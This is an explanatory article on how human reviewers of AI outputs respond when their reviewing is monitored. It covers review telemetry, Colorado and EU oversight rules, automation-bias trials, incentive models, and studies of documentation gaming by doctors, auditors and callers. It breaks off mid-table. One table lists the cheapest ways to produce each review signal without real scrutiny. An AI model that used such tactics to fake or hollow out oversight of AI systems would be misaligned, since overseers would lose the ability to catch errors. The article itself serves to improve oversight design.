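# How human overseers of AI adapt when their reviewing is monitored

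## What is recorded about people who review AI, and why

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person, called a *reviewer* or *overseer*, to check an AI system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. Radiologists do this when they read a scan that software has already marked. Loan officers and benefits caseworkers do the same kind of work, as do engineers who approve code written by an AI agent. Lawmakers and companies rely on reviewers as a safeguard, and many now want evidence that the safeguard is operating. Much of that evidence is *oversight telemetry*, which is data about reviewers' behaviour, such as how long they looked, what they opened and how often they disagreed with the AI.

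Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that ranks 200 applicants for a warehouse manager's job. She opens the ranked list at 10:02, clicks on the CVs of the top eight, moves one applicant from fifth place to ninth, enters "strong logistics background, meets criteria" as her reason, and approves the shortlist at 10:09. The hiring software records every step, so a manager can later see how long she took, which CVs she opened, what she changed and the reason she gave. The manager cannot tell from the log whether she read the CVs, or whether she would have noticed if the tool had marked down everyone with a gap in employment.

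*Scrutiny* is the examination that could reveal an error. A *review record* is the evidence of scrutiny that a reviewer leaves, such as a timestamp, a ticked box or a written reason. Careful scrutiny usually leaves a good record, but a reviewer can also produce one with almost no scrutiny.

This kind of record is fairly new for recruiters. Drawing on 20 years in the industry, Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that employers tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they made decisions. The essay also cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers by the firm JobAssist. Among people who use several AI systems, 59% said delegating to those systems and managing them was a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

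### The signals and what they cost to produce

Six kinds of telemetry are recorded often. They differ in who produces them and, a good deal more, in how easily a reviewer can produce them without reviewing anything.

| Signal | Who or what produces it | Cheapest route without scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| *Review time*: the interval between opening an item and deciding on it | The software's clock | Leave the item open and do something else |
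| Evidence opened: the files, pages or images the reviewer called up | The software, from the reviewer's clicks | Open each file and close it again |
| *Override rate*: the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects | The reviewer's decisions, which the software counts | Change a few outputs where either answer would pass |
| Written reasons | The reviewer | Paste a stock phrase, reword the AI's own explanation or let a chatbot write one |
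| Sign-off: a tick, signature or approval | The reviewer | Click |
| Results on *seeded errors*: known errors that someone places in the queue on purpose | The employer plants them and the reviewer flags them, or does not | Learn to recognise the planted items |

A sign-off records who is responsible for the decision, but it takes only one click, so it shows very little about the work behind it. Review time is harder to fake because the minutes have to pass, but the reviewer may not be paying attention, and one who opens twenty applications in separate browser tabs can log time on all of them at once. Written reasons used to require some thought, but they require much less now that a language model can produce a fluent, case-specific paragraph from a file the reviewer has not read.

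The override rate is hard to interpret even when everyone is honest. Suppose the ranking tool is right 98% of the time. On average, a perfect reviewer would override 2% of its outputs, and a reviewer who approves everything would override none. But over 50 items, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the tool makes no errors, in which case both reviewers would record zero overrides. A low rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that the reviewer isn't checking, while a high rate may mean that the tool is inaccurate, that the reviewer is careful, or that the reviewer has heard that low rates look suspicious.

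Employers would most like to know a reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of items containing a real error that the reviewer flags. In ordinary work they can't calculate it, because nobody knows which items contain errors. They can estimate it by seeding errors, or by a *blind second review*, in which someone reviews a sample of items again without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Both methods require extra money and staff time, whereas the review software already records time and clicks. That probably explains much of why dashboards are full of these weaker signals.

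### Who asks for the records

Some of the demand comes from inside organisations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a set of layers. In its hospital example, a radiologist uses an AI tool that flags bleeding in head scans. The layer above consists of software that records diagnoses for audits, a senior radiologist who audits decisions, and safety officers who watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The hospital can therefore use the same log to check the AI tool, check the radiologist and satisfy a compliance officer. The radiologist using the tool may not know which of these purposes her clicks will serve.

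The rest of the demand for these records comes from the law. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people oversee "high-risk" AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It does not require a log of overseers' behaviour, so an employer who wants to prove compliance has to decide what to record, within the limits that labour and data-protection law set on monitoring workers.

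The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. The paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, but it advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself where people rely heavily on its recommendations.

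Authority matters as much as attention in the EDPS's account. Reviewers may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding a machine that turns out to have been right. The paper's starkest example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020, when about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, however much review its minutes might have recorded.

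American rules come closer to requiring the telemetry itself. On 19 November 2026 Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules under the state's law on automated decision-making technology, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Staney quotes the adopted text, the state presumes that an AI output materially influenced a hiring decision if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer looked at it before or during the decision.

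The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. By Staney's account the rules list what counts: 

- an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the AI's output;
- the time reasonably necessary to do it;
- the authority to conduct such a review, and the expertise;
- a decision that was not consistent with the AI's output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot rebut it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, says that claiming a human made the final decision is not a rebuttal by itself.

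A successful rebuttal exempts the tool from the law for that decision. An employer who cannot rebut must send rejected candidates an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If a candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without AI assistance. The record of the recruiter's behaviour can therefore help the employer avoid these duties, whether or not the recruiter catches any bad rankings. The last item on the list also gives the employer a reason to want some disagreement on record, even if the tool's output doesn't warrant it.

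California's regulations, which start on the same day, create a similar incentive. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that replace human decision-making, so a system with "human involvement" is exempt. That requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) takes a similar approach to federal hiring. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* generally keeps an AI-assisted product out of the government's "high-impact" category when an official has independently reviewed the supporting data, evaluated the logic and adopted the result. OPM's reason is that the independent review gives the decision its own justification, and it does not consider human oversight alone sufficient.

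Applicants may also hear about the review. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* included a model letter to a student who had won only half a scholarship. The letter includes the statement that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". Whoever sends such a letter will want a record that supports this statement.

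In its comment on the draft, the lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) objected that businesses might have as little as two months to set up a review process with qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence, and tracking and documentation. Kerry Thornhill, by contrast, wanted records of what reviewers had actually considered, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October. It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce the law. Staney noted in early December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, that companies get 60 days to cure a violation, and that a court had suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

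The EDPS defines good oversight by its results, as do Gaube and colleagues, who would judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The American tests instead list the conditions for a good review (time, authority, expertise) and the evidence it leaves. This choice is understandable, because regulators can inspect a file but cannot easily find out whether a company's decisions improved. But it means they depend on records that look alike even when the reviews failed for quite different reasons.

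### Unable, trusting or strategic

Suppose the ranking tool misreads an applicant's employment dates and puts a strong candidate in 60th place, and the recruiter approves the list. She may have been unable to see the error because the screen showed her the tool's summary and not the dates it had extracted. Perhaps she could have seen it but didn't check carefully, because this was her ninth list of the day and the tool had been right for months. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. Or perhaps she knew that her manager's dashboard flags anyone who spends under five minutes or opens fewer than five CVs, so she spent five minutes and opened five CVs to avoid being flagged. This is *strategic compliance*, which means satisfying the measure of scrutiny with less effort than actual scrutiny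 would take, and it may not break any rule.

Her log could show five minutes, five CVs and an approval in each of these cases, but the remedies have little in common. A reviewer who cannot see the error needs better information or a different job. One who trusts too much may need fewer lists, or a screen that makes her commit to a view. Closer monitoring might well sharpen her attention, but it does not help a reviewer who cannot see the error, and a strategic reviewer learns from it where the threshold is.

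A medical trial from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to notice an AI's errors, and how hard it is to tell whether reviewers missed them because they couldn't see them or because they trusted the AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten sounds to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. Half the physicians saw the AI's advice before they answered.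 The other half had to record their own answer first and could then revise it, a technique called cognitive forcing.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly. These reviewers mostly failed as a check on whether the AI was still working, though nothing suggests that they were cutting corners.

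Physicians often judged the murmurs correctly at first, then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's advice. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of first answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks. The accuracy of final answers did decline, and in the last three blocks accuracy with the advice was lower than the physicians' unaided accuracy. Physicians also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

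A monitoring dashboard could have given a misleading picture of these physicians. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override. The physicians overrode the AI 58% of the time, which most managers would take for vigorous oversight, but they accepted the other 42% of its outputs, all of which were wrong. In the first block, the AI was wrong on one sound in ten and the physicians were wrong on nearly 19% of their answers, so at least 8% of all their answers must have overruled correct advice. The cognitive forcing group would have had the most impressive record, with an independent judgement for every case, but in the final block it scored 52%, about chance, against 65% for the physicians who saw the advice first.

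The trial has limits. It isolated one skill in a laboratory, and the blocks always came in the same order. Its system fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, which few clinical systems do. The mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as the total failure, so the researchers cannot separate their effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows trust more starkly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions helped produce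 the higher figures, so those figures overstate what the radiologists could do alone, and some of the drop may reflect a lack of skill rather than trust. The heart-sound trial is more informative here because it recorded unaided answers from half its physicians.

An employer with only a log has no such baseline. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, concludes from the heart-sound results that executives should seed known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. This would expose reviewers who miss errors, but would not by itself show why they miss them.

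There are no comparable trials of strategic compliance. Few studies have directly observed people who oversee AI while knowing that their reviewing is being scored, and neither experiment was designed to test the effects of such scoring. Nobody rewarded the physicians for replaying a recording or penalised them for agreeing too often. Most of the evidence on how people respond to that pressure comes from other monitored workers, including doctors, auditors, baseball umpires and drivers. Like the recruiter, they are judged by a trace of their work, but they differ in how soon anyone can tell whether a decision was right. A camera can check an umpire's call within seconds, while hardly anyone ever learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

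## Why effort moves from checking to the record of checking

Suppose a caseworker checks an AI tool's decisions on benefit claims and has 120 seconds for each one. Every second she spends recording her review is a second she cannot spend reading the claim. Call her seconds of scrutiny *e* and her seconds of record-making *s*. Her manager cannot see *e*. He sees only a score,

m = a·e + b·s,

and he penalises any score below a threshold. The numbers a and b are the points that one second of each activity earns. Reading earns something, because it adds to her review time and she opens files as she goes. Typing a reason or ticking boxes will often earn more per second, since those are the things the software counts.

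If she wants only to pass as quickly as possible, her choice depends on whether a or b is larger. Reaching a threshold of M points takes M/a seconds of reading alone or M/b seconds of recording alone, and no mixture is faster than the quicker of the two. She passes fastest by only recording if b is larger, and by only reading if a is larger. Only reading would also be fastest if the score counted only real errors she had found. If a and b are equal, any split takes the same time. Raising the threshold makes her do more of whichever is faster, but it never moves her from recording to reading.

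Scrutiny and recording are linked when the reviewer cannot produce the record without doing the reading. For example, a form might require the two employment dates that the AI compared. Someone who has read the claim can fill it in within seconds, while someone who hasn't must find the dates first. The simple sum no longer describes that form, because time spent recording brings her no credit until she has done the reading.

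### An honest reviewer who catches less

Most reviewers presumably care about errors as well as scores. A caseworker might want to catch as many errors as she can while still meeting a threshold of 180 points. Reading earns her 1 point a second and recording earns 3. Reading for the full 120 seconds would earn only 120 points, so she records for 30 seconds and reads for 90.

Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching an error after t seconds of reading is 1 − exp(−t/60), so each further second is equally likely to reveal an error she has not yet found. If she reads for 90 seconds, her chance of catching an error is 78%.

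Her employer then requires a written reason for every decision, which raises her recording time from 30 seconds to 75. In the model, this is the same as raising the threshold to 270. Her reading time falls to 45 seconds and her catch rate to 53%, though every record is complete. The table compares her with a colleague who only wants to pass as quickly as possible.

| | Before the rule (threshold 180) | After the rule (threshold 270) |
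|---|---|---|
| Conscientious caseworker | Reads 90 s, records 30 s, catches 78% | Reads 45 s, records 75 s, catches 53% |
| Colleague who only wants to pass | Reads 0 s, records 60 s, catches none | Reads 0 s, records 90 s, catches none |

Every reason the conscientious caseworker writes is true, and she would read for longer if she had the time. But she now misses 47% of errors, up from 22%, while her manager sees a fuller file. He also sees the same score for her and her colleague, as he did before the rule. To get back to missing 22%, she would need 165 seconds per claim, or about 38% more staff time.

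Writing a reason can make people think, so some of the 75 seconds may well count as scrutiny. But in this example, reviewers would have to find as many errors during the 45 extra seconds of writing as they would in 45 seconds of reading to keep the catch rate the same.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a curve of this form as a standard way to model how checking effort reveals AI errors. Research on search usually assumes it too, although *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) examines when the assumption is valid. It is least safe when some errors are much harder to find than others. If obvious errors take 20 seconds to find on average and subtle ones take 200, cutting reading time from 90 seconds to 45 lowers the catch rate from 99% to 89% for the obvious errors and from 36% to 20% for the subtle ones.

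### What the employer should reward

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the pay affects which of these teachers spend time on as well as how hard they work. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.)

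Leaving out a correction for noisy measurement, their formula for the best reward on the measured task is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured work and a little more unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work, and it depends on how burdensome the worker finds the effort. When each second spent recording is a second not spent reading, the fraction is close to one, so the employer should reward recording only if it is worth more than the reading it displaces. When doing one makes the other easier, as with the form that requires the dates, the fraction is negative and a larger reward makes sense.

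Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus. In their example, a customer hires a home-repair contractor and can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the contractor finds punctuality and attention to detail equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality will lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time.

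For the caseworker, this would mean not scoring the record at all. But the proof assumes that people willingly do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer asks. If caseworkers stop reading once nobody scores them, dropping the score gains nothing. Another remedy in the article is to split easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so that one caseworker reads and someone else compiles the file.

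A second measure can also help. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one. The teacher may therefore be able to make studying the best strategy, even if cheating is a quicker way to raise either mark alone.

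The same arithmetic applies to the caseworker. Suppose she has two scores, and each second of reading adds one point to both, so 120 seconds of reading gets her 120 on each. If a second of faking adds 1.5 points to one score, splitting 120 seconds of faking between the two gets her only 90 on each. If it adds 3 points, she gets 180 on each, more than she would by reading. The two methods give equal scores when faking adds 2 points a second. Above that rate, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, no scoring rule that rewards higher marks will get a purely score-driven person to do the wanted work. If one score takes almost no time to fake, as written reasons now do with chatbots, she has reason to read only if the other score is at least as slow to fake as to earn honestly.

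### Why not just pay for correct decisions?

An employer that could find out which decisions were correct could ignore the records and reward accuracy, but the reward would become less effective as the AI improved. If a tool is right 98% of the time, a caseworker who catches and corrects 78% of its errors raises accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. If the tool is right 99.8% of the time, the same effort adds about 0.16 points, so the bonus for each correct decision would have to be ten times as large to make the effort equally worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

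Even an unmonitored caseworker might read less as the AI improves. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker weighs the effort of checking against the chance that the AI is wrong, the chance of noticing the error and the gain from correcting it. On the 60-second curve, if each second of reading takes her the same effort, every halving of the AI's error rate cuts her worthwhile reading time by 42 seconds. A caseworker who reads for 90 seconds when 2% of decisions are wrong would read for 48 seconds at 1% and for 7 seconds at 0.5%. Her catch rate would fall from 78% to 55% and then to 11%. About 0.45% of decisions would go out with an uncaught error in all three cases, because she would use the AI's improvement only to save time.

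She can behave this way without any bias or mistaken belief about the AI. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking skill can abruptly tip a worker from checking the AI's output to passing it on unchecked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats a reviewer who skims an agent's proposed code change as weighing effort against benefit. It cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. That suggests making the checking itself easier, which no score does.

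### Who exploits weaker auditing

Experiments with ordinary workers mostly support the prediction that people attend more to what is measured. Hong and colleagues tested it in Chinese factories, and *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (Klein, 2013) reports that, as predicted, people favour tasks with measurable output over equally important ones without it. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, students were hired to identify euro coins, and only the quality of their work was monitored. Quality improved only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. Lateness carried no penalty, and punctuality fell substantially whether or not the penalties for mistakes were harsh.

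However, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) argue in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that paying for measured output can signal that the employer is good at monitoring in general, so workers take more care over the unmeasured part too. This could happen with reviewers, though probably only until they learn what the manager can see.

The best evidence on what people do when they notice that nobody is checking comes from a telephone fundraising company in 1994. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed an experiment across its 16 call centres. Employees earned a bonus for pledges, so they could earn more by logging false ones. To discourage this, the company called back a fraction of the donors and docked the employee's pay for "bad calls". It classed a bad call as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging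 or had only wanted information. Each callback cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible.

The company had cut its callback rate in stages from 25% of pledges to 10%. On 1 June it cut the rate to 5% at 12 centres. At the other four it secretly raised the true rate to 25% but reported only some of the results, so that employees there appeared to face rates of 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Neither the employees nor their supervisors knew about the experiment, and the company changed some of the apparent rates partway through the 14 weeks it ran.

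On average, there were about 2 suspicious calls for every 100 verified pledges. An apparent audit rate of zero raised that number by about 3 in the following week, compared with a rate of 25%. The estimated increases at the other apparent rates were uneven, at 0.6 for a rate of 2%, 1.9 for 5% and 0.2 for 10%.

Individual records show that some employees reacted quickly. In the first week, each suspicious call that the company left unreported predicted about 1.3 more from the same employee a week later, compared with about 0.5 over the whole experiment. Suspicious calls that the company did report predicted no such increase. Pledges that donors had changed their minds about did not rise sharply at the zero-audit centre, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

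The employees could have worked out the audit rate by talking to each other. Nagin and colleagues estimate that, at a 10% audit rate, an employee who cheated about four times a week would have about a 25% chance of going a week without a reported bad call. Three such employees comparing notes would have about a 1.6% chance of finding that none of them had a bad call reported that week.

Many employees did not take advantage. At the zero-audit centre, 16 of the 39 who had answered a survey logged more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first, so 23 did not. Attitudes towards the employer explained part of the difference. Among employees with a better-than-median opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious call predicted 0.89 more the next week, against 1.60 among those with a worse opinion. (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports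 this as the second group making 79% more bad calls, but the 79% is the gap between those two responses.)

One result went against the standard economic account, in which people with the least to lose should cheat most readily. Employees who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job reacted more strongly than those who thought it would be easy (1.31 further calls compared with 0.73). The researchers speculate that some of these employees had trouble with impulse control, which also hurt their job prospects.

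This bears on the fixed-wage argument because some people keep working honestly when they could get away with less. An employer that stops scoring reviewers would therefore not lose all their scrutiny, though it would probably lose some from particular reviewers. Heavier monitoring can also do harm if it wears down the goodwill of those who would have checked anyway.

The comparison with AI oversight is loose, however. The callers fabricated pledges for money, whereas a reviewer who skims mostly saves time. The company had high turnover and paid about what many employees could earn elsewhere, and employees were not randomly assigned to centres. The company could also ring a donor within hours to ask whether the pledge was real, while a caseworker's manager usually has nobody to ring.

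### The test for later evidence

The company could detect the cheating only because it kept separate figures from hidden callbacks. Supervisors at the zero-audit centre received no reports of bad calls, but the callbacks found 124 suspicious ones in one week among the 39 surveyed employees.

Evidence about monitored reviewers needs a similar second measure, one that reviewers cannot improve just by producing a better record. A monitoring scheme should be judged by whether it improves the catch rate or only the record. The written-reason rule fails this test because the files became fuller while the catch rate fell by 25 percentage points. Often the test cannot be applied, because the records alone don't show whether the catch rate changed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, makes this point about logs that hold only accept or reject decisions,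 and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes it about counts of the code that passes a human reviewer.

A higher catch rate doesn't by itself show better checking. A caseworker who flags every claim will catch every error, so researchers also have to count how often reviewers flag correct decisions. They also have to compare catch rates before and after monitoring began, or with and without it, on errors of similar difficulty. Few studies of monitored workers do all of this, and many report only that reviews took longer or that forms were filled out more fully.

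## Written records: documentation that improves without the work

Two hospital studies had observers or cameras in the room, so they had a measure of the work besides the written record. The doctors and nurses in these studies resemble reviewers of AI in that they write the records that serve as evidence of their own work, and usually nobody compares those records with what they did.

### Notes and checklists compared with the work

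Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. They looked at the parts of the medical note that cover the physical examination and the review of systems, in which the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 groups, such as breathing or digestion. Software often fills in both parts automatically. Since 1995, federal rules had tied American doctors' payments partly to what they documented, so a longer note could bring in more money.

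Trained observers noted each step of the examination on a form, and two audio recorders captured the questions. The people who read the notes did not know what the observers had seen. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how doctors take histories and examine patients, and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. When a symptom could belong to more than one group, the counting rules favoured the doctor.

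The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the symptom groups in the notes. The median note listed 14 symptom groups, while the median recording supported five. Much of that gap came from a stock phrase saying that all other systems were negative. Doctors used it in 97 of 177 notes, and the researchers counted it as a claim that the doctor had covered all 14 groups. When they ignored the phrase, the confirmed share of symptom groups rose to 54.2%. For the physical examination, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

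The unsupported entries were concentrated in the examinations that probably mattered least. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers did not corroborate 3 of 55 documented abdominal or genital examinations (5%), compared with 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations (82%). The doctors seem to have done the examination that the complaint called for and let the template fill in the rest. Counting only the unsupported entries would therefore have overestimated the danger to patients.

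The study covered only nine doctors from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data once they learned its purpose. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who may not have noticed when a doctor examined something at a glance. Doctors may also have gone back to a patient when no observer was present.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the written record. The surgical safety checklist requires the team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves, and to go through a list aloud. The hospital's version had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off in the electronic record. The record showed that teams completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. Nurses recorded team introductions in 43 operations, but the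 video showed them at the required point in three.

But the two figures measure different things. The researchers credited an item only if someone said it aloud at the right stage, whereas a nurse could tick the box for a check that a colleague had done silently or earlier. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, the clip that measures blood oxygen, but mentioned the check aloud in only one operation, while nurses ticked it in 36. Every team counted its instruments and sponges aloud, but mostly too early to be credited at the final stage. An early count can miss a sponge that someone uses later, so the timing is a real safety problem, but the nurse who ticked that box was recording a count that had taken place. Sometimes the record understated the work. All 45 teams confirmed the patient's identity before the anaesthetic, but nurses ticked that box only 39 times.

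Neither mismatch proves that anyone intended to deceive. The studies also can't show that auditing or payment caused the mismatches, because both looked only at hospitals where the documentation rules already applied. Berdahl and colleagues chose two sites partly to see whether different billing pressures produced different notes. Each doctor behaved much the same at both sites, which could mean that billing pressure mattered little or that doctors keep their habits when they change sites.

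### False, copied, late and empty entries

Suppose the recruiter from the earlier example approves a shortlist, and her file contains the note "checked employment dates against CV" for every applicant. The note could mislead her manager in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

She may never have checked, in which case the entry is false. A manager can expose this only with evidence from outside the text, such as a log showing that she never opened the CVs.

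She may have checked some applicants and pasted the sentence under all of them. Copied text like this can be true in one file and false in the next, and it is a poor guide to who worked harder. The recordings supported a median of five symptom groups when the emergency doctors used their stock phrase, and four when they listed the groups individually. The doctors who used the phrase had not asked about fewer symptoms, although the phrase implied they had asked about many more.

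Or she may have checked on Monday and written the sentence on Friday, after hearing that an audit was coming. A late entry can be accurate, but by then the writer knows what the file needs to contain and may be reconstructing the check more than remembering it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, has set an earlier deadline for completing audit files. Its *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* gives less opportunity for improper alteration as one reason.

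Finally, she might write "reviewed the application and agree with the ranking", which is accurate even if she only glanced at the application and contains nothing that anyone could check. Berdahl and colleagues had to set aside 272 of the 1,701 body systems (16%) in the notes they studied because an observer could not check what the doctor had written. For example, a doctor can write that a patient's breathing was unlaboured after a look from the doorway, but writing that the lungs were clear to auscultation implies using a stethoscope, which an observer can verify.

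Penalties for false entries don't apply to vague ones and may well encourage them, since a sentence with no checkable content can hardly be false. An employer that wants to use reviewers' reasons as evidence has to ask for details, such as which dates the reviewer checked, which document they came from, and what the reviewer would have done if the dates had differed.

### What inspection changed for financial auditors

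Auditors check a company's accounts and keep a file of how they did it, and inspectors later judge the audit largely from that file. *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) is based on 55 surveys and 20 interviews, collected between 2012 and 2017 from auditors of various ranks and firms. The auditors described the inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury. They also thought inspection had improved audit quality.

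The same auditors said that passing inspections had become so important that firms managed inspectors' impressions and documented too much, and that auditors thought less critically because they were ticking boxes. Some felt that attention to the audit process had crowded out technical accounting, which could eventually make audits worse.

These accounts are compatible, since inspection could stop auditors skipping basic steps and also take time from the judgements that no inspector's form covers. But Westermann and colleagues report only what auditors perceived, and did not test whether audits caught more errors in the financial statements. People under inspection have reasons to resent the paperwork and to say their work is good.

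Research on the largest firms' internal inspections gets closer to the work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that audit partners could predict when their firm would inspect them and even which of their audits it would choose. Their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. (At KPMG, staff went further and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect.)

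*The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, the published version of this research, reports some evidence that the client's financial reporting improved in the inspection year, which suggests the extra effort was not all paperwork. The team's effort fell back to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team worked harder on later audits of the same client. In those later audits, the client's reporting improved if the PCAOB had not judged the firm's inspection programme deficient.

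A caseworker who can guess which AI decisions her manager will audit could check those properly and hurry through the others. The audited files would then accurately show how she reviewed those cases, but would make her review of the rest seem more careful than it was. This problem is separate from false documentation, and better documentation does not solve it.

Inspection results can also improve because the inspectors become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the suspicion that the PCAOB's programme is under pressure to ignore problems at the largest audit firms, though the direct evidence for this is thin. A company would easily miss this explanation for better results if the managers who scored its reviewers' files also had an interest in good scores.

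### When British family doctors were paid for recorded quality

The best evidence on how rewards change a written record comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the UK's National Health Service introduced for family doctors in 2004. At first it accounted for 20–25% of a practice's income. Doctors earned points for items such as the share of heart patients whose last blood pressure reading was at or below a target. Some items needed only a tick from the doctor, while others drew on laboratory results and prescriptions, which entered the record automatically. Researchers could therefore compare measures that were easy to improve on paper with measures that mostly required actual care.

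Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the programme. One year after payment began in 2004, the median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its previous trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. The median gain at one year was 24.3 points for complex tasks such as diabetic screening, which doctors can't usually fit into an ordinary appointment, compared with 3.8 points for treatments. Many indicators were already improving before payment began and some were near their ceiling, so the review may understate what payment achieved.

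The changes were easier to interpret when payment ended, because recorded quality had been steady beforehand. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) analysed 2,819 English practices after the NHS stopped paying for 12 indicators in 2014. Recorded lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points within a year. Thyroid testing, which updates the record automatically, fell by 12.1 points. Six indicators that the NHS still paid for hardly changed.

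Scotland abolished its whole scheme of financial incentives for primary care in 2016 but kept collecting the data, while England went on paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries. Scotland's figures fell most where the doctor had the most control over the record.

| What practices recorded | How it entered the record | Scotland relative to England after three years |
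|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Tick box | −40.2 points |
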